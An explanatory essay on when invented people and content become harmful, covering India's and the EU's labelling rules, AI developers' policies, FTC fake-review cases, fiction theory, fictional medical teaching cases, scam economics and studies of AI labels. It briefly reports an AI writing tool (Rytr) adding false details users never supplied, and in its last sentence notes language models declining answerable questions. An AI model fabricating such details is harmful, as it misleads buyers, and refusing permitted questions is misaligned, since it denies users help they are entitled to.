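India adopted a comparable test in February 2026, when it amended its rules for online platforms. The amended rules apply to artificial audio, images and video that appear real and that people are likely to perceive as indistinguishable from a natural person or a real-world event. The person need not be anyone in particular. Platforms must ensure such content is labelled, and large social networks must ask users to declare it and then take steps to check their answers.

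India's rules exclude illustrative, hypothetical and template content created in good faith, as long as it doesn't result in a false document or record. This exception covers a trainer who makes a sample application from an invented customer, but not a fraudster who submits the same form to a bank. India's test therefore depends partly on intent, unlike the Commission's.

### What AI developers allow

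Developers' rules apply earlier, when someone asks a model to invent something. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 explicitly prohibits deceptive content such as fake reviews. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit deceit, fraud, scams, spam and impersonation in general terms, whereas an earlier version named false comments and reviews. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits fraud and other deceptive actions, including impersonating an individual, living or dead, to deceive.

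Google's clause against impersonating an individual, living or dead, wouldn't cover Carol, because she is an invented customer, but Google's and OpenAI's general bans on deception would. Applying for credit as Carol would break all three companies' rules against fraud.

None of the companies prohibits invented people as such, which makes sense because novelists need characters and designers often invent typical customers to help them plan a product. Someone who asks for 15 realistic reviews of a dehumidifier may want to flood a shopping site, test the layout of a web page, or train software to detect fakes. The reviews could be identical in each case, and the developer usually can't see where they end up. Its policy therefore has to depend on the user's purpose, which a model can only infer from the request.

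American regulators briefly held a company responsible for details its AI tool invented. Rytr sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews. In its 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the service added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed. Those details would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted the review, even an honest customer who wanted help with the writing. The commissioners voted 3–2 for an order that banned Rytr from selling any service that generates reviews.

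In December 2025, after the White House instructed the FTC to review its past AI cases, the agency set the order aside in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. The FTC's new leadership found that the alleged facts didn't support a violation and that the order unduly burdened innovation. Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the original order, was by then chairman.

One can reasonably argue that the user should be held responsible instead, because only the user knows whether the details are true and decides whether to publish them. That argument is weaker when the tool adds details the user never supplied. A customer who asks for help describing a quiet dehumidifier and gets back an invented story about two winters can delete the story, but the tool has made it easy to leave in.

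### Enforcement so far

In the United States, the FTC has begun to enforce its rule on reviews. It sent ten warning letters in December 2025, threatening penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In April 2026 it announced a settlement with TruHeight, a company that sells supplements meant to make children taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews that TruHeight's website presented as coming from customers. The reviews were still on the site in November 2024, a few weeks after the rule took effect.

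In the TruHeight case, employees posed as customers who didn't exist. NutraIngredients' *FTC order in TruHeight case signals scrutiny of height claims* (2026) quotes the complaint's statement that the reviews didn't come from "actual, existing consumers". A co-founder told the outlet that the company had already addressed these practices.

According to the complaint, TruHeight had also used bots with fake social media profiles. The complaint cites an email in which one of the founders worried that the bots didn't sound or look like real people and that other users were flagging them. The email is useful evidence for a regulator because it suggests that the company was trying to make the profiles more plausible and knew why that mattered.

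According to the FTC, the final order imposes a $4 million judgment on TruHeight and its owners, but once they pay $750,000 the rest is suspended because they can't afford the full amount. The order also bars them from falsely claiming that a reviewer exists. The case also included unsupported health claims, so the payment wasn't for the invented customers alone.

A May 2026 lawsuit involves invented businesses as well as fake reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes the complaint against Premium Home Service, which employed no technicians but allegedly created listings for local repair companies, each with a nearby address and a local phone number. The defendants allegedly gave these companies five-star reviews, some with pictures of real people used without permission. Those people have their own grievance, but the case doesn't depend on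 it, since customers paid for repairs that often never took place.

Enforcement of the AI Act's labelling duty has barely started. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller companies face the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities, so the complaint doesn't have to come from someone who was impersonated. Makers don't have to label deep fakes from before 2 August 2026.

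About 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content by the end of July, according to Reed Smith. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code, while other companies have to show by other means that they comply. The firm also reports that most scrutiny of synthetic content still comes from consumer and data protection authorities. Data protection law covers real people's information, so it offers little help with Carol. A consumer authority can act for the people she misled, because leaving out the label may itself be misleading under consumer law.

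## What the plausibility test catches wrongly and what it misses

How convincing an invention is accounts for only part of the harm it does. Somebody also has to come across it, act on it and lose something as a result. The expected harm is roughly a product:

expected harm = people reached × chance of taking the thing for real × chance that a believer acts on it × average loss per act

Plausibility mainly affects the second factor. The example below compares a realistic character in a novel, Carol Whitford's review, and a crude scam letter offering a share of a stolen fortune for a fee. The numbers are assumptions, though the 60% is close to the share of fake reviews that Meng and colleagues' participants accepted.

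| | People reached | Take it for real | Believers who act | Average loss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character in a novel | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | $20 | $20 |
| Carol's review | 5,000 | 60% | 5% | $100 | $15,000 |
| Crude scam letter | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 20% | $2,000 | $40,000 |

A hundred readers think the character is real, and one of them buys a train ticket to see her village. The letter is the least plausible of the three but does the most harm, because it reaches so many people and each victim loses so much.

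The product leaves out people who lose without believing anything, such as lawyers who spend hours looking for an invented court case.

### Realistic fiction

Plausibility depends on the setting as well as on realism. If realism alone counted, most good novels would be judged harmful, since a novelist may give a character a street, a job and an illness with far more care than the seller took over Carol. But people who buy a novel know it is fiction. The European Commission's guidelines make the same allowance for castles in video games.

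Philosophers have tried to explain what readers do with a story if they don't believe it. Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) starts from children's games. Children in a wood may agree that tree stumps are bears, and then imagine a bear wherever they find a stump. According to Kroon and Voltolini's *Fiction* (2011), Walton thinks a text is fiction if its function is to serve as a prop in such a game, so that readers are supposed to imagine that what it describes is true. Gregory Currie's *The Nature of Fiction* (1990) focuses instead on the author, who intends readers to make believe the story and to do so because they recognise that intention.

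In 1980 the *Washington Post* published "Jimmy's World", an article about a child heroin addict. The journalist, Janet Cooke, had made much of it up, and she later returned the Pulitzer Prize it won. The philosopher Harry Deutsch calls the article fiction, because Cooke did everything a novelist would normally do. On Currie's account it isn't fiction, because she wanted readers to believe it. Currie's distinction is more useful for judging harm, since the same boy in a short story would have misled hardly anyone.

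Friend (2008) argues in *Imagining Fact and Fiction* that imagining doesn't distinguish fiction from nonfiction. Eric Schlosser's account of a slaughterhouse in *Fast Food Nation* makes readers picture the scene as vividly as a novel would, though all of it is meant to be true. People can also imagine something they already believe. Friend cites an experiment in which the psychologist Alan Leslie pretended to pour tea into two empty cups and then turned one upside down. When he asked two-year-olds for the empty cup, they pointed to that one, which they imagined was empty and which really was empty.

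This is a good objection to defining fiction as writing that invites readers to imagine, but it matters less here. Schlosser invites readers to believe in the slaughterhouse as well as imagine it. A novelist invites them only to imagine the heroine, so they don't come away falsely believing that she exists.

Novelists do, however, invite readers to believe some of what they write. Currie calls most fictional works "a patchwork of fiction-making and assertion", and Kroon and Voltolini point out that historical novels have to be more or less right about much of their setting. A reader of a medical thriller knows that the surgeon is invented, but may well believe that the 2019 Harlow trial she mentions is real. The trial is more likely to mislead, even though the word "novel" on the cover applies to both.

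### Teaching cases that doctors took for real

Readers can also come across an invention with nothing to show that it is fiction. Since 2000 *Paediatrics & Child Health*, the journal of the Canadian Paediatric Society, has published short columns that teach doctors about childhood illnesses through individual patients. Most or all of these patients were invented, but the journal didn't mention this in the columns. In 2026 it added corrections to 138 of the columns, according to Retraction Watch's *A medical journal says the case reports it has published* (2026).

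The Canadian Paediatric Society says in *Separating fact from fiction* (2026) that it had asked for fictional cases and that nobody meant to mislead. It apologises for not telling readers and accepts that they understandably took the patients for real. In terms of Currie's account, the writers may have wanted readers to treat the patients as imaginary, but readers had no way to recognise that intention.

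The corrections followed a *New Yorker* article in which a co-author of one column, "Baby Boy Blue" (2010), admitted that the case was made up. The column described a baby who showed signs of opioid exposure from breast milk while his mother was taking codeine. According to the Investigative Journalism Bureau's *‘Deeply troubling’*, the column supported a now-discredited theory that babies could be poisoned in this way. The toxicologist David Juurlink, who disputed the theory for more than a decade, says the theory led to large numbers of babies getting formula instead of breast milk. The theory was older than the column, so the invented baby can't account for all of those cases.

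The Bureau found at least 117 citations of the 138 columns, and at least 2,194 citations of the papers that cited them. The larger number is weak evidence of harm, because an author can cite a paper without relying on everything in its reference list. AusDoc's *Medical journal acknowledges 138 case reports were works of fiction* reports that the journal's editor, Joan Robinson, defended the columns by saying that almost all described conditions so well known that nobody would cite a single case. The columns average less than one known citation each, so she seems to be right about most of them. But one invented case that changes how doctors advise mothers can do more harm than all the others together.

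Juurlink doesn't object to fictional teaching cases if the journal discloses them, and Medical Brief quotes Robinson's promise that future columns will disclose this in the text itself. That is better than a notice elsewhere in the journal, because people copy and quote the text. But the journal's blanket correction may now be telling doctors to disregard a real case. Farah Abdulsatar, a paediatrician who wrote one of the 138 columns, says hers was real.

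### Inventions that have to look real

Some inventions are useful only if they are realistic. Suppose a hospital wants an outside company to test its new software. It shouldn't hand over patients' records, but it can generate 10,000 artificial ones with a realistic mixture of ages, illnesses and misspelled names. If every artificial patient were called Test and born on 1 January, the software might pass and then fail on real records. The programmers know that the patients don't exist, so they aren't misled. But someone could later find the file without its description and analyse it as real data, so the safest place for the warning, as with the teaching cases, is inside the file.

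Pseudonyms are a harder case, because readers often do believe in the name. Suppose Ellen Marsh really does run the dehumidifier for two winters and likes it, but she signs her honest review "Carol Whitford" because she doesn't want her neighbours to know that her house is damp. The man who reads it believes that Carol exists, but he buys the machine because he thinks an ordinary customer used it and liked it, which is true. A plausibility test applied to the name would wrongly class this review as harmful. The test works better when applied to the belief that buyers act on, which is that an ordinary customer liked the machine.

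Sometimes a warning that something is invented would defeat its purpose. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, a survey experiment on AI labels by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, asked participants whether they had used DeepMorph, an AI tool that does not exist. The researchers excluded from the analysis the twelve participants who said they had. The question could catch careless participants only because the name was plausible and nobody had warned them. The expected harm was close to zero because participants could not buy DeepMorph or do anything else about it.

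### Scams that hardly anyone believes

The plausibility test misses crude scam letters, which are harmful even though few people find them plausible. The best-known kind is the Nigerian scam email. In a web catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), the computer scientist Cormac Herley asks why people who lie about everything else don't also lie about the country, when so many recipients associate Nigeria with fraud.

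His answer is that a ridiculous letter saves the scammer work. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence, and most people who reply to a believable letter would become suspicious before they paid. The scammer can't tell in advance who is gullible, but an absurd letter puts off nearly everyone who isn't.

Suppose each correspondence costs the scammer $50 in time and each victim pays $2,000. The crude letter below is from the earlier table, and the other figures are also assumptions.

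| | Replies | Victims | Victims pay | Correspondence costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude letter | 100 | 20 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Believable letter | 5,000 | 40 | $80,000 | $250,000 | −$170,000 |

In Herley's model, pursuing everyone in a group is profitable only if the share who will eventually pay is greater than C/(G + C), where C is the cost of a failed attempt and G is the net gain from a successful one. Here the threshold is 50/(1,950 + 50), or 2.5%. Of the people who answer the crude letter, 20% pay, compared with 0.8% of those who answer the believable one.

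The believable letter would still do more harm if somebody sent it, because it finds twice as many victims, but Herley argues that nobody would profit from sending it. A regulator who looked only for convincing frauds would therefore overlook the letters people receive. It also follows from his argument that the factors in the product aren't independent, because making the letter more absurd lowers the chance that a recipient believes it but raises the chance that a believer pays.

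Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counted the emails people send, not the ones that succeed. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian letters and earn almost nothing, while a few better liars make the money. The objection is fair, because Herley explains how an absurd story could be profitable but has no data showing that it is.

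His argument also depends on the cost of correspondence. If a program could handle each reply for $1, the crude letter would make $39,900 and the believable one $75,000. As correspondence gets cheaper, scammers have more reason to write believable letters, and the plausibility test should miss fewer scams.

An invention can also become more believable with repetition. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that people rate a claim as more accurate if they have seen it before, even when it is only slightly plausible. Repetition didn't make entirely implausible claims, such as "The Earth is a perfect square", seem more accurate. Someone who tests plausibility only when an invention is new may therefore underestimate how believable it will become.

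### Whose judgement counts

Most recipients of a scam letter find it absurd, but 20 believe the offer is genuine and pay. If plausibility is judged by what a typical recipient would believe, the letter counts as harmless. If it is judged by what the most credulous recipient would believe, the letter counts as harmful, but so does a novel whose heroine a hundred readers thought was real. Considering the intended audience helps a little, since the scammer is writing for credulous people and the novelist isn't.

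Audiences differ measurably in what they believe. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users AI-made pictures of news events and asked whether the events had taken place. Older participants believed in the events more, and those with better internet skills believed in them less. Being 20 years older went with an increase in belief of about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 20 participants were 55 or older, so the study is a poor guide to how elderly people would respond.

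### Do labels work?

The same experiment tested labels, which seem an obvious way to stop people from believing a harmless invention by mistake. Each participant saw 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. One group saw no labels. For the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on the same scale, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations. But participants who had seen labels also believed unlabelled images slightly more, by 0.019, perhaps because they assumed that anything artificial would be labelled.

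Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, had found the same thing with fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines. They showed that a rational reader would respond this way, by the same Bayesian reasoning that applies to cues in reviews. Suppose 50 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers put warnings on 20 of those. Of the 80 headlines without a warning, 50 are true, so the chance that one of them is true rises from 50% to 62.5%. If the fact-checkers also mark 20 of the true headlines as true, 30 true and 30 false ones remain unmarked, and the chance returns to 50%. In an experiment with 1,568 people, marking true headlines as true removed the effect on which headlines people would consider sharing.

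Among the German participants, belief increased mostly for the real photographs, where the increase did no harm. Belief in unlabelled AI images rose by only 0.011, which could be chance. Even if that rise was real, the labels did more good than harm, because half of the AI images were labelled. But if a platform labelled only one AI image in ten, rises of 0.011 for each of the other nine would cancel a drop of 0.09 for the labelled one. This calculation is pessimistic, since people who rarely see labels have less reason to infer anything from a missing label.

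Labels can also make people doubt true claims. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, had 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judge true and false claims, some with AI images and some with human-made ones. Participants rejected 84.9% of the false claims shown with AI images when those images were labeled, compared with 82.1% when they were not. But the labels also led them to believe fewer of the true claims shown with AI images and more of the false claims shown with human-made ones. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have treated "AI-generated" as a sign that the claim was false, although the label describes only the picture. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which had 11,044 respondents, also found that labels reduced belief in true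 posts.

Labels on text may do less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels naming a human or an AI as the author had no significant effect on how much messages about public policy persuaded participants, although 94.6% of those who saw such a label believed it. One possible reason is that an argument for a policy can be good whoever wrote it. But Carol's account of two winters with the machine is worthless as evidence if nobody had that experience. A label might therefore work better on her review than on a policy argument, but none of these experiments tested reviews.

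A label's wording may affect what people do more than what they believe. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises research in which a label that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people meant to share or engage with a post, while a warning that the post could mislead discouraged sharing more. It also describes a study by Li and Lu, in which people responded better to AI-made news images when the stated reason for using them was privacy rather than saving money, but still trusted the news organisation less than when it used photographs. Labels therefore reduce trust in honest users of artificial images, even when they have a good reason for using them.

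### Comparing the tests

The table compares the results of each test for the three inventions. Under the labelling test, anything invented must come with a clear notice that it is invented.

| Test | Character in a novel | Invented reviewer | Crude scam letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real target | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if it names nobody real |
| Plausibility to a typical reader | Allowed | Caught | Allowed |
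| Plausibility to the most credulous reader | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Intent to deceive | Allowed | Caught if deliberate | Caught |
| Reliance | Allowed, with rare exceptions | Caught once someone buys | Caught once someone pays |
| Labelling | Allowed, as the cover says "novel" | Caught | Caught |

The intent test works well here, but it would excuse both the Canadian journal and the careless employee who publishes a language model's invented review. The reliance test gives sensible answers, but only after somebody has lost money. The labelling test is sensible in principle, but the scammer won't add a label, and the rule would also forbid Ellen's pen name and the question about DeepMorph.

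A combination handles all three cases. An invention would count as harmful if either of these is true:

- Its maker means somebody to believe it and lose by it, however few people do.
- Its form and setting lead people to believe it, and the expected harm is substantial, whatever its maker intended.

The scam letter meets the condition about intent, as does Carol's review if the seller wrote it to deceive. "Baby Boy Blue" meets the condition about expected harm, and so would the review even if an employee published it by accident. The novel, the pen name and DeepMorph meet neither condition. Where nobody meant any harm, a correction or a clear notice will often be enough, while deliberate deception may deserve a penalty. Ellen's case would still need the real-target test if a seller used her name without permission, because her complaint doesn't depend on whether any buyer loses money.

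The main drawback of this combination is that it requires evidence that is hard to get. Intent is difficult to prove, and nobody knows most of the numbers that are multiplied to get expected harm. If one recipient in a million believed the scam letter instead of one in 10,000, its expected harm would fall from $40,000 to $400. A regulator can measure the plausibility of a review by showing it to a few hundred people, but would need tens of thousands to find even a handful who believed the letter. Companies would have to guess at these numbers before they published anything. Some would probably drop harmless inventions to be safe, much as some language models decline questions they could have answered.
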